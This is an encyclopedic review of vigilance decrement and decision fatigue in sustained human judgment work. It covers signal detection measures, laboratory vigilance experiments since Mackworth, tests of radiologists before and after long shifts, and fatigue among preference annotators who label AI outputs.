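# Vigilance decrement and decision fatigue in prolonged human judgment work

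## What can change when someone judges for hours

Much paid work involves judging one item after another, such as X-ray images, parts on a production line, callers to a medical helpline, or pairs of answers from a chatbot. Since the 1940s, researchers have asked whether people get worse at such work as the hours pass, and they use two main terms for what may go wrong. A *vigilance decrement* occurs when people miss more rare targets, or detect them more slowly, the longer they work on a task. *Decision fatigue* is the hypothesis that making many decisions pushes people toward easier or default choices later.

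Judgment work includes rare-target search, case decisions and preference annotation. In rare-target search, almost every item is fine, and the job is to catch the one that isn't. A factory inspector who pulls cracked parts off a belt does this all day, and somebody can check the inspector afterwards because each part either has a crack or doesn't. Case decisions require a ruling on every item. Nurses on 1177, Sweden's national medical advice line, question each caller and then rate the problem's urgency on a five-level scale, but how urgent it really was may never be known. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) used the service's records to test for decision fatigue. Preference annotation is the newest of the three. Annotators are paid to read two outputs that an AI system produced for the same request,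 such as two replies to a question about a tax form, and mark the better one. Developers then train AI systems on those marks.

### Four things that go by the name of fatigue

A judge who complains of tiredness at four in the afternoon may be affected by time on task, time of day, sleep loss, or cumulative exposure. Time on task is how long, or for how many items, a person has worked since the last break. Time of day affects alertness through the body clock, whether or not the person is working. Sleep loss is already present when the judge starts the first item. Cumulative exposure builds up over weeks or months. For example, a content moderator who has watched violent video every working day since spring may judge differently by autumn. A sustained change of this sort in a rater's condition is a *rater state shift* if the work caused it and it may alter the labels. Distinguishing these four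 causes matters because only time on task returns to zero after a coffee break.

In ordinary schedules, time of day and time spent working increase together, and the items being judged may change too. At four in the afternoon, someone who started at nine has already worked for hours. Andersson and colleagues discarded measures based on clock time because the mix of medical problems among callers shifts over the day, so ratings could rise in the afternoon even if the nurses hadn't changed. They looked instead at the window in which morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Nurses deep into a shift and nurses who have just started answer calls at the same time of day, and which of them gets a given caller is close to random. This is a *quasi-random comparison*, in which ordinary scheduling, rather than an experimenter, assigns similar cases to fresher and more tired judges. Time on shift still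 isn't quite time on task, since nurses take breaks, so they also compared calls before and after a break.

Time on task, sleep loss and time of day have had different effects when researchers varied them separately. In a 2022 driving-simulator experiment, *The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day*, people spent more time outside a defined safe zone as they lost more sleep, and more near 09:00 than near 17:00. Time on task had no detectable effect on that measure, though steering is very different from judging cases. *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that people feel increasingly sleepy during night shifts until about the seventh hour, but not during day shifts. The paper cautions that sleepiness ratings may miss the cumulative effect of sustained work, so a day shift could still impair the judgment of people who feel wide awake.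 There is also some physical evidence that the types of fatigue differ. In *Eye Movements Discriminate Fatigue Due to Chronotypical Factors*, Cazzoli, Antoniades and colleagues (2014) reported that eye movements during free viewing can distinguish fatigue caused by working at the wrong hour for one's body clock from fatigue caused by time on task.

Time on task is a rough measure of mental effort, because a work log shows the same hour whether the cases were obvious or very difficult. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects*, a 2019 review, notes that even a short task can tire people if it is demanding enough.

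### How the vigilance decrement and decision fatigue differ

The term "vigilance decrement" describes an observation without implying a cause. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace the research back to Norman Mackworth's clock-watching experiments of 1948 and conclude that no single explanation will cover the 75 years of results since.

The definition of decision fatigue includes a cause. Andersson and colleagues reason that hard decisions take mental effort, because people have to gather information, weigh options and imagine outcomes, and that prolonged effort becomes unpleasant. The unpleasantness discourages further effort, so the person puts in less and falls back on rules of thumb and safe options. They derived two predictions about the nurses from this. A tired nurse who gathers less information from each caller has to rely more on prior beliefs about callers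 in general, so her ratings should converge on her own most common rating. She should also rate more calls as urgent, because a high rating is the safe answer when a serious condition seems unlikely but ruling it out would take more questions.

The "easy" choice differs from one job to the next. For a nurse it may be to escalate, and for a parole judge, in the field's best-known study, it was supposedly to refuse release. Andersson and colleagues argue that the predicted direction is seldom obvious beforehand and easy to rationalise afterwards. They give the example of a fatigued nurse, who might end a call sooner because she asks less, or later because she takes longer to absorb each answer. Unless a researcher names the default in advance, almost any trend across a working day can be interpreted as decision fatigue.

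Explanations of vigilance decrement and decision fatigue have shifted in a similar direction, from a mental resource that runs down to a person who weighs the effort against other things the mind could be doing. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, recount this shift for vigilance, and *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* (2026) does so for decision fatigue. The two effects can also look alike in the data. Someone who searches for rare targets has a default answer too, "no", and a drift toward it produces more misses, as does a real loss of the ability to spot the target.

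### Signal detection theory

Suppose the inspector misses more cracked parts in the third hour than in the first. Cracked and sound parts may have become harder for her to tell apart, or she may now require a clearer crack before she pulls a part. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure for each of these changes.

Signal detection theory starts from the idea that impressions are noisy. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of holding a 20-gram weight in one hand and an 18-gram weight in the other. If someone repeats the comparison often enough, the lighter weight will sometimes feel heavier. On those occasions the feeling itself is wrong; the person isn't guessing. Similarly, each part on the belt gives the inspector some impression of being cracked. Cracked parts give stronger impressions on average, but a sound part with a scratch may give a stronger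 one than a part with a hairline fracture. The impressions can be drawn as two overlapping bell curves along a line, with sound parts to the left and cracked parts to the right. The inspector picks a point on the line, called her criterion, and pulls every part whose impression exceeds it.

When an inspector pulls a cracked part off the belt, it is a hit, and when she leaves one, it is a miss. Pulling a sound part is a false alarm, and leaving it is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of targets that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of non-targets that get a "yes". The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F are enough to describe her performance.

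One more tool turns these rates back into distances on the line. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is 0 for a judge who cannot tell targets from non-targets at all, and it grows as the overlap shrinks. The measure c is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point midway between the curves. A positive c means a leaning toward "no", and a negative c a leaning toward "yes". (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

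Accuracy depends on both how well a person can tell targets from non-targets and how readily they say "yes". Wixted compares a person who has a hit rate (H) of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.16 with another who has H = 0.98 and F = 0.50. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they discriminate about equally well, but the second says "yes" far more readily. Given equal numbers of targets and non-targets, the first scores 84% correct and the second 74%.

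In this example, 20 of every 1,000 parts the inspector checks have cracks. In the first hour, H is 0.80 and F is 0.10. Later, H falls to 0.70. The table shows three possible explanations for the fall.

| | H | F | False alarms per 980 sound parts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 0.80 | 0.10 | 98 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later: stricter criterion | 0.70 | 0.055 | 54 | 2.12 | 0.54 |
| Later: lower sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.10 | 98 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
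| Later: ignores one part in eight | 0.70 | 0.0875 | 86 | 1.88 | 0.42 |

A manager who counts only cracked parts sees the same thing every time: 16 caught at first, 14 caught later. All the information that separates the histories lies in the sound parts. If false alarms fall to about 0.055, the inspector discriminates as well as ever and has only become more reluctant to say "yes". If they stay at 0.10, the two curves have moved closer together. (Two extra misses out of twenty could easily be chance, too, which is a standing problem wherever targets are rare.)

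A rise in c doesn't by itself show that a judge has become more reluctant to flag things. The c column rises even in the row for lower sensitivity, where the inspector is no more reluctant to pull a sound part than before. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which shifts when the curves move closer together.

Stanislaw and Todorov report that quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their response bias changes. They add that the remedies based on this finding would fail if the cause were reduced sensitivity. Reminding an inspector of the consequences of a miss may loosen her criterion for calling an item faulty, but it won't help her see a crack she can no longer make out.

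Many vigilance tasks produce hardly any false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that this invalidates the comparison, because an F already near zero has no room to fall when the criterion tightens. If the inspector makes no false alarms among 200 sound parts, early or late, her rate of zero has no z-score, so analysts commonly substitute half an error, 0.5/200 = 0.0025, in both periods. When H falls from 0.80 to 0.70, d′ then drops from 3.65 to 3.33, even if she only raised her criterion. The formulas also assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect, and yes/no answers alone cannot test it. If the widths differ, moving the criterion also changes d′.

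### Lapses

A *lapse* is an item that a person answers without attending to it, so the answer carries no information about the item. The inspector has looked at every part so far, but in the last row of the table she ignores one part in eight and lets it pass. Both of her "yes" rates fall by an eighth, H from 0.80 to 0.70 and F from 0.10 to 0.0875. The formulas then give a lower d′ and a higher c, even though her sensitivity and criterion did not change on the parts she looked at. Klein and Feltmate make the general point that a period of inattention is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

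How inattention affects the measured results depends on how the judge responds to the parts she ignores. If she tossed a coin on those parts, her hit rate (H) would be about 0.76 and her false-alarm rate (F) 0.15. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.75 and a criterion (c) of 0.16, so she would seem to have become less sensitive and slightly readier to say "yes".

H and F are only two numbers, so they can't determine four unknowns: sensitivity, criterion, how often the judge lapses, and how often a lapse ends in "yes". Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, got further by using items of varying difficulty. An attentive judge errs mostly on borderline items, whereas a judge who has lapsed is as likely to miss an obvious target as a faint one. Participants watched sets of four three-digit numbers, a new set every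 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, and pressed a key when the numbers seemed to come from a source averaging 510 rather than 490. Across 180 people, hit and false-alarm rates barely changed. But the model estimated that lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of trials and "yes" guesses during lapses fell from 70% to 56%, while judgment on the attended trials improved slightly. These changes were small and partly cancelled out, so they would have made almost no practical difference to an employer over those 12 minutes. Still, a steady hit rate is weak evidence that the judge's state is steady.

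The same kind of analysis has changed what researchers believe about sensitivity. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found evidence of stricter criteria, lower sensitivity and more lapses in 99 young adults. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, tested 356 participants with a fast, noisy display chosen to encourage sensitivity losses. They again found stricter criteria and more lapses, but decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They also traced an earlier report of such a loss to a misspecified model. Experiments that compute d′ directly from hits and false alarms still find large drops. In an 18-minute task in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), d′ among people who got no feedback fell by about 1.1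 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. Lapses could account for some of that drop, but the hit and false-alarm rates alone are not enough to determine how much.

### Preference labels and the missing answer key

Computing H and F requires knowing which items were targets, which is seldom possible in preference annotation. Preference labels are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest version. Annotators rank a language model's outputs by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. Where several people have ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority vote. They use the results to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores any output, including ones no person has read. Training adjusts those scores until the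 outputs that annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The developers then adjust the language model so that it produces more of what the reward model scores highly. The basic idea dates to 1927, when, as Wixted recounts, Louis Thurstone realised that the share of people who choose one brand over another can measure the psychological distance between the two. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, use the same labels to train the language model directly, without a reward model.

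Some comparisons have a right answer, as when one reply gets a sum wrong. But if the question is simply which output the annotator prefers, Coyne argues that the answer need not be evidence of anything beyond that preference. Developers use substitutes for a right answer. One is a set of "gold" labels that they write themselves, which tests whether annotators judge as the developers would. Another is inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often different people give the same item the same label, often with a correction for chance (kappa). Agreement is a sensible check when all the annotators are trying to apply the same standard. Coyne considers it inappropriate when they are supposed to represent a varied population, because they should be expected to disagree. An annotator who disagrees with the majority in the fourth hour may be tired or may just have different taste.

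Psychologists call choosing the better of two items a forced choice. Stanislaw and Todorov note that it involves no criterion, since the judge compares the two impressions with each other and not with a cut-off. A preference annotator therefore can't become stricter in the way an inspector can, but can develop a habit, such as favouring the left-hand reply or the longer one. One check that needs no answer key is intra-rater consistency, which is how often one person gives the same item the same label on a second occasion. However, an annotator who always clicks on the left will appear perfectly consistent unless the second showing swaps the order.

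## Laboratory experiments on sustained attention

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay for hours at a time, watching radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. The operators were thoroughly trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, yet they missed more blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, including how long a radar shift should last.

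Mackworth built a laboratory stand-in for the radar screen. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one step per second. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and participants had to report the double jump. There were 12 double jumps in every 20 minutes, or about one per hundred movements.

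In the longest sessions, people watched the pointer for two hours. Most of the decline came early, though accounts differ on its size. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 National Academies chapter on monitoring by tank crews, reports that detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly. Shalev calls the early decline drastic. In later experiments with other tasks, at least half of the eventual loss typically came within 15 minutes, and the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes. These figures are averages, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals seldom follow the smooth curve that fits their group.

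Mackworth also tried several ways of interrupting the decline. A 30-minute rest between two 30-minute sessions restored performance completely. Other participants watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but their detections rose sharply after the only message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point, but the warning had no effect. According to Klein and Feltmate, however, feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decrement.

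The watchers recovered after the telephone call without resting, which is hard to explain if they were simply worn out. It is less clear why the call helped. The message was encouraging, but a phone call is also a welcome event in a dull hour, and the danger-zone warning was just as much an appeal for effort. The effect of feedback is similarly hard to interpret, because feedback can inform people, motivate them or just break the monotony. It does seem to help, though. In the 18-minute task in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by about 1.1 standard deviations without feedback but only 0.4 with it.

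### A stricter criterion or lower sensitivity?

Mackworth counted detections, and most early researchers paid little attention to false alarms, which they assumed were guesses that a simple correction could remove. In 1961 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent told a symposium on vigilance that this was a mistake. He and Margaret Gregory had asked people how confident they were in each answer. The pattern of answers fitted signal detection theory rather than guessing, with people demanding more evidence before they said "yes" as the watch went on.

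The version published in 1963 concluded that time on task made the criterion stricter but did not change sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate note the irony that detections did not fall in that study, so it offered an explanation for a decrement its own participants had not shown.

In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion. Their participants watched a smoothly moving clock hand for brief pauses. Sensitivity (d′) fell over the session, even in a forced-choice version where people had to pick the interval containing the pause, so their response criterion could not affect the result.

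Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, the target was a slightly brighter flash, and participants answered every flash with "yes" or "no" and "sure" or "not sure". d′ again held steady. They suggested that sensitivity might fall only when the task required difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this very unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had seen d′ fall in both easy and hard versions of their task, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range of difficulty.

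For the next decade, most of the evidence favoured a change in the criterion. In 1969 Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall, d′ didn't change, and the criterion became stricter, especially when targets were rare. In 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 further applications of it and found that the criterion consistently became stricter over time. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

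A stricter criterion can reflect learning rather than tiredness. People often start a session expecting more targets than there are, so they say "yes" too often. As they learn how rare targets are, they say "yes" less, which reduces both hits and false alarms. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supported this explanation. If it is right, part of the laboratory decrement occurs because participants are adjusting to an unfamiliar target rate. An inspector who has known for ten years that 2% of parts have cracks has much less to learn about the target rate during a shift.

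### Parasuraman's taxonomy and the 1995 meta-analysis

Jane Mackworth found a clue to the disagreement when she had people watch a series of flashes for brighter ones. Their d′ fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman, at first with Roy Davies, sorted the published experiments by the kind of comparison each item required and by *event rate*, which is how often items appear, whether or not they are targets.

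In a *simultaneous* task, the observer has everything needed for the judgment in view, as when an inspector holds each part against a reference part. In a *successive* task, the observer has to compare the item with a standard held in memory, as when the inspector must remember what a sound part looks like. Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when a task was both successive and fast, with an item at least every 2.5 seconds or so, and that even then it might not fall. The criterion grew stricter in every kind of task.

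Parasuraman tested this in 1979 with sounds presented either 15 or 30 times a minute over three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, people listened for a noise burst that contained a tone. In the successive task, every sound was a tone and the target was slightly louder. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and rate, but d′ fell only in the successive task at the faster rate. Because only the simultaneous task had background noise, Parasuraman ran a second experiment with pairs of flashing lights. People lost sensitivity when they had to notice that both lights were dimmer than usual, but not when only one light dimmed or when a small circle appeared in one of them. The loss of sensitivity therefore seemed to depend on having to remember a standard.

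This result stood until 1995, when Judi See and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 conditions. They added a distinction between *sensory* targets, such as a change in brightness, and *cognitive* ones, such as a particular digit. For each condition, they divided the change in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the unexplained variation in that change. The mean effect was 0.71, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. The table shows the results by task type, as reproduced by Klein and Feltmate.

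| Type of task | Mean loss at a low event rate (number of conditions) | Mean loss at a high event rate (number of conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory targets, simultaneous comparison | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Sensory targets, successive comparison | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Cognitive targets, simultaneous comparison | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Cognitive targets, successive comparison | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

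(The numbers in brackets add up to 136 conditions, not 138.) The largest figure is for slow, simultaneous, sensory tasks, though it comes from just seven conditions. This conflicts with Parasuraman's account, on which only successive tasks with a high event rate should show a loss. See and colleagues concluded that real losses of sensitivity were far more common than earlier reviewers had believed.

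Pace still mattered in some combinations. In a regression on the same data, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to 1.0 at the fastest in successive sensory tasks, and from near zero to 0.5 in simultaneous cognitive tasks. In the other two combinations, a faster pace slightly reduced the predicted loss. The 0.71 figure is in statistical units, so an effect of that size could mean many extra misses or very few.

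The tasks in the cognitive rows are the closest to office judgment, but their results are the least settled. Gyles and colleagues review several contradictory findings. In a 1984 experiment, people watched pairs of digits, and their detections fell over the session when the rule for a target was simple (the digits differ by no more than one) but rose when the rule was more complicated. Other researchers failed to reproduce the rise. Gyles and colleagues also doubt that d′ suits such tasks. People don't have a noisy impression of whether 4 and 5 differ by one, so their errors are more likely to be slips or guesses, which can appear in the formulas as a spurious loss of sensitivity.

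### False alarms and people who stop looking

In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that the evidence for sensitivity loss in modern vigilance tasks was largely an illusion. Their main objection was that the false-alarm floor described in the previous section can make a stricter criterion look like a fall in d′.

The researchers supported the argument with an experiment in which people watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, all the other words were everyday objects, which people would rarely mistake for animals. For the second group, the other words included creatures without four legs. These lures appeared as often as the targets and caused many false alarms. Both groups seemed to lose sensitivity when the researchers pooled all the non-targets, but when they compared only targets with lures, the loss disappeared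 and the stricter criterion remained.

Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* that the experiment used an untraditional task and that its designers had misread earlier research and neglected work on expectancy and individual differences. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues passed over much of the literature, but such criticism doesn't remove the statistical problem. A related problem affects A′, an index that researchers often use instead of d′ because they can calculate it even when false alarms are very rare. In simulations with sensitivity held constant, A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral. Klein and Feltmate are now cautious about a small drop in A′, from about 0.905 to 0.886, that their own laboratory had reported.

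The other threat to the evidence is that lapses of attention can pass for lost sensitivity, as they did for the inspector who ignored one part in eight. This problem is as old as the dispute. In 1963 Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett proposed that the important decision in a long watch is whether to attend to the display at all. Researchers could do little about lapses until they began to estimate them separately, using items of varying difficulty. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, applied this method to data from 553 people and found evidence of lapses where there had appeared to be a loss of sensitivity. The later results of *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* were consistent with this finding.

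Skinner and Giesbrecht recommended a different remedy, the Continuous Temporal Expectancy Task. Images appear one after another, most for a standard time, and people respond when one stays on screen slightly longer. Detection can fall within three minutes, so researchers can produce the decrement several times in one session and collect more data on it. False alarms are normally rare in this task too, but experimenters can increase their number, for example by making targets more common.

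Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, then ran the task with 56 people. Standard images lasted 800 milliseconds and targets 1,200, and each person did the task with targets as 10%, 15% and 20% of the images. Detection fell over time at all three rates. Sensitivity (d′) also fell, by 0.093 per unit of time in the analysis, while the criterion (c) rose by 0.052. People were more sensitive when targets were more common. Taken alone, the experiment supports both sides of the old dispute. However, participants responded only to targets, so the record was the same whether a person had stopped looking or had judged the image to be standard.

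The follow-up, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), removed that ambiguity by requiring a "short" or "long" answer to every image. Hits and false alarms both fell, and the criterion became stricter, but this time d′ did not change detectably. People failed to answer more often as time passed, but these omissions did not cause the shift in criterion. Unrecorded lapses may have caused the fall in d′ in the study a year earlier. However, the follow-up also ran at about half the pace, with images of 1,640 and 2,040 milliseconds, and answering every image may itself keep people engaged. A direct test would change only the response rule.

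The best-supported causes of the decrement are now stricter criteria and more frequent lapses. Sensitivity losses may still occur in fast tasks that load memory, and Klein and Feltmate think dismissing them altogether is unwarranted. They want researchers to redo the classification of tasks that Parasuraman and See attempted, using methods that distinguish lost sensitivity from lapses and from a false-alarm floor.

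### Why performance declines

Theories of the decrement differ over what a tired watcher lacks, and so over what would help. According to *overload* theories, telling targets from non-targets for a long time uses up a limited mental resource faster than the mind can replace it. A break should help by letting the resource recover. Extra pay shouldn't help for long, since motivation doesn't restore the resource, and a change of task should help only if the new task draws less on it. Harder tasks do often produce steeper declines, and sleep loss makes them worse. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a three-hour experiment in which a monotonous watch raised people's stress hormones, as did a hectic task of pressing buttons, levers and pedals. This is evidence that monitoring takes effort, but not that it uses up a resource.

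According to *underload* theories, performance declines because the task is so monotonous that people get bored and begin to do it mindlessly. If so, any interruption should help, even one that isn't restful, and a more varied or demanding task should hold attention better. Pay should help to the extent that it makes the work more engaging. Mackworth's telephone call fits this account well, as do experiments in which people performed worse on an undemanding task alone than when they also had a second task.

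According to mind-wandering theories, attention withdrawn from the task goes to the person's own thoughts. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) had 310 students press a key for every digit except 3 during a ten-minute online task. They interrupted the students 15 times to ask where their attention was. Accuracy fell by about 7% from the first third of the task to the last, while reported mind wandering rose by 26%. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (r = −0.48). This doesn't establish which came first, since a student who starts making mistakes may give up and think about something else.

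Thomson, Besner and Smilek had earlier proposed a version of this theory called *resource control*. In their account, the mind's resources stay constant and its default is to wander, but the control that keeps attention on the task weakens with time. Breaks, rewards and new tasks should help if they renew that control. The theory is less clear on why control weakens.

According to *opportunity-cost* theories, performance declines because people continually weigh the value of carrying on against what else their minds could be doing, mostly without being aware of it. If so, performance-related pay should reduce the decline for as long as the pay remains worth the effort. A change of task should help if the new task seems more worthwhile, and a break should help if it satisfies the wish to do something else, even if the person gets no rest. A more attractive alternative within reach, such as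 a phone on the desk, should make the decline worse.

The evidence on motivation is mixed. Schwartzman and colleagues found that students who reported more motivation or interest had smaller increases in mind wandering and in the variability of their response times. But their accuracy did not decline detectably more slowly, and they rated their motivation only after the task, when they may have had some idea of how they had done. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards introduced during a watch improve performance only briefly. The improvement is hard to explain with a strict overload theory, and its short duration is hard to explain with a simple opportunity-cost theory. One proposal that combines the two theories is that brain cells have a small reserve of stored sugar that they use only when the reward justifies it, but there is little direct evidence for this so far.

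Changing the pace of work should distinguish between the theories, because overload should do most harm when items come quickly and underload when they come slowly. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people in two experiments detect targets while doing a driving-based tracking task for about 12 minutes. The timing of the declines varied with the measure and the presentation speed, and Rann and Almor concluded that overload, underload and opportunity cost all played a part. Another experiment found steep declines under low and high mental load but none at an intermediate level, although this result doesn't always replicate. All the theories predict that breaks help, so testing breaks does little to distinguish between them, and varying pay or adding difficulty is more informative.

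### Comparing a real job with the laboratory

Peter Hancock has argued that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter imposes a pointless monitoring task on people who have no stake in the outcome. Hemmerich and colleagues accept that motives and stakes differ at work, but cite similar declines in realistic studies of automated driving and in surveillance and military monitoring. The more features a job shares with a laboratory task, the more the laboratory result applies to it. The features below, most of them from *Vigilance and Target Detection*, have tended to produce larger decrements or poorer detection.

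- Targets are faint or brief. Stronger signals make performance more stable, and detection improves as targets stay visible longer, up to about four seconds.
- Targets are rare, and they come at irregular times or in unpredictable places. A job in which every item needs a real decision, such as choosing between two chatbot replies, lacks this feature.
- Items arrive quickly and at a pace the worker doesn't control. Irregular arrivals make it worse, because they remove the short pauses in which a watcher can safely look away. People who set their own pace tend to do better.
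- The worker has to compare each item with a remembered standard. Two replies side by side look like a simultaneous task, but an annotator who must also recall a long set of guidelines is doing a partly successive one.
- Nobody tells the worker about misses and false alarms during the session.
- The task still requires deliberate effort after training. In one experiment, people who had practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic showed no decrement.
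- The worker must watch several sources at once. The evidence here is inconsistent: in one study, people monitoring three displays declined almost from the first signal, while in others people monitoring 6 to 36 sources for hours barely declined, although they missed many signals throughout.
- The watch continues for more than about 15 minutes without an interruption. Very demanding tasks can produce a decline within the first few minutes.

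## Tests of radiologists before and after a day's work

Most of the people in the laboratory experiments were novices at a task that meant little to them. Radiologists have years of training, and their mistakes can harm patients. To find out whether radiologists tire in the same way, researchers have had the same radiologists read the same images when fresh and when tired. The researchers know in advance which images contain a fracture or a tumour, so they can count misses and false alarms.

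### A working day's reading

In the best-known of these tests, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues gave 40 readers 60 bone examinations, half of them with fractures (*Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, 2010). Twenty were attending radiologists, who are fully qualified, and 20 were residents, who are still training. Each reader took the test before doing any clinical reading and again after a day of it, which averaged about eight hours according to the news site HealthLeaders. After the day's work, the readers felt more tired and their eyes focused less accurately.

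Their average area under the ROC curve fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This area is the probability that a reader will give a higher suspicion rating to a randomly chosen examination with a fracture than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on how readily the reader says "yes", so a fall means that readers became worse at telling the two kinds of examination apart, not just more reluctant to report a fracture.

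Krupinski told Diagnostic Imaging that the difference was "small, on the order of 4%". This figure is the proportional fall in the area under the ROC curve, not the share of extra fractures missed. The number of extra errors depends on the reader's criterion for reporting a fracture. If the ratings follow the two equal bell curves of signal detection theory, d′ fell from about 1.70 to 1.48. A reader with a neutral criterion would then get about 48 of the 60 examinations right in the morning and 46 in the evening, with one more missed fracture and one more false alarm. But a reader who kept the false-alarm rate at 10% would catch about 66 of every 100 fractures in the morning and 58 in the evening, eight fewer.

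The cause could be the hours of reading or the time of day, because everyone took the second test late in the day.

A CT scan is harder to read in one respect, because the reader has to scroll through a stack of cross-sections. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2012), in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, tested 22 attending radiologists and 22 residents on 100 chest sequences, half of which contained a lung nodule. Accuracy again fell after a day's work (p = 0.025). According to Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, the residents' accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, while the attending radiologists showed no such decline.

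The CT result is fragile. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2012) gave interim results for 40 readers in *Is diagnostic accuracy for detecting pulmonary nodules in chest CT reduced*. The area under the ROC curve was 0.86 for rested readers and 0.83 for tired ones, with a p-value of 0.09 even on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a decline. Adding four readers, or changing the analysis, was enough to bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

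Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* that expertise may limit the effects of fatigue, and some evidence supports this. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that in the fracture study, too, residents' detection fell more than that of attending radiologists. However, detecting a decline in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the groups differ, especially with about 20 people in each.

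Taylor-Phillips and Stinton also describe a third experiment by Krupinski's group, which found no effect. Twenty radiologists read CT scans of patients with multiple injuries after eight hours of clinical work, and the researchers compared them with 20 rested readers from earlier studies. For major fractures, the areas were 0.945 and 0.944. This design was weaker because the tired and rested readers were different people, and major fractures may be so easy to spot that a small loss of accuracy would not show.

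### After a night shift

The largest drop in accuracy was after night work. In *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*, Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018) tested five faculty radiologists and seven residents on 20 bone X-rays, 15 of which had a moderate to subtle fracture. The "fatigued" session was at 8 a.m., after a shift from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The average area under the curve was 0.926 in the "not fatigued" session and 0.806 after the night shift, a gap more than three times as large as in the fracture study by Krupinski and colleagues.

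The "not fatigued" session took place at 4 p.m., near the end of a nine-hour day, so Krupinski's tired readers would have counted as "not fatigued" here. Both sessions followed many hours of work, so the difference between them mostly reflects overnight work and the sleep loss that goes with it, rather than time on task.

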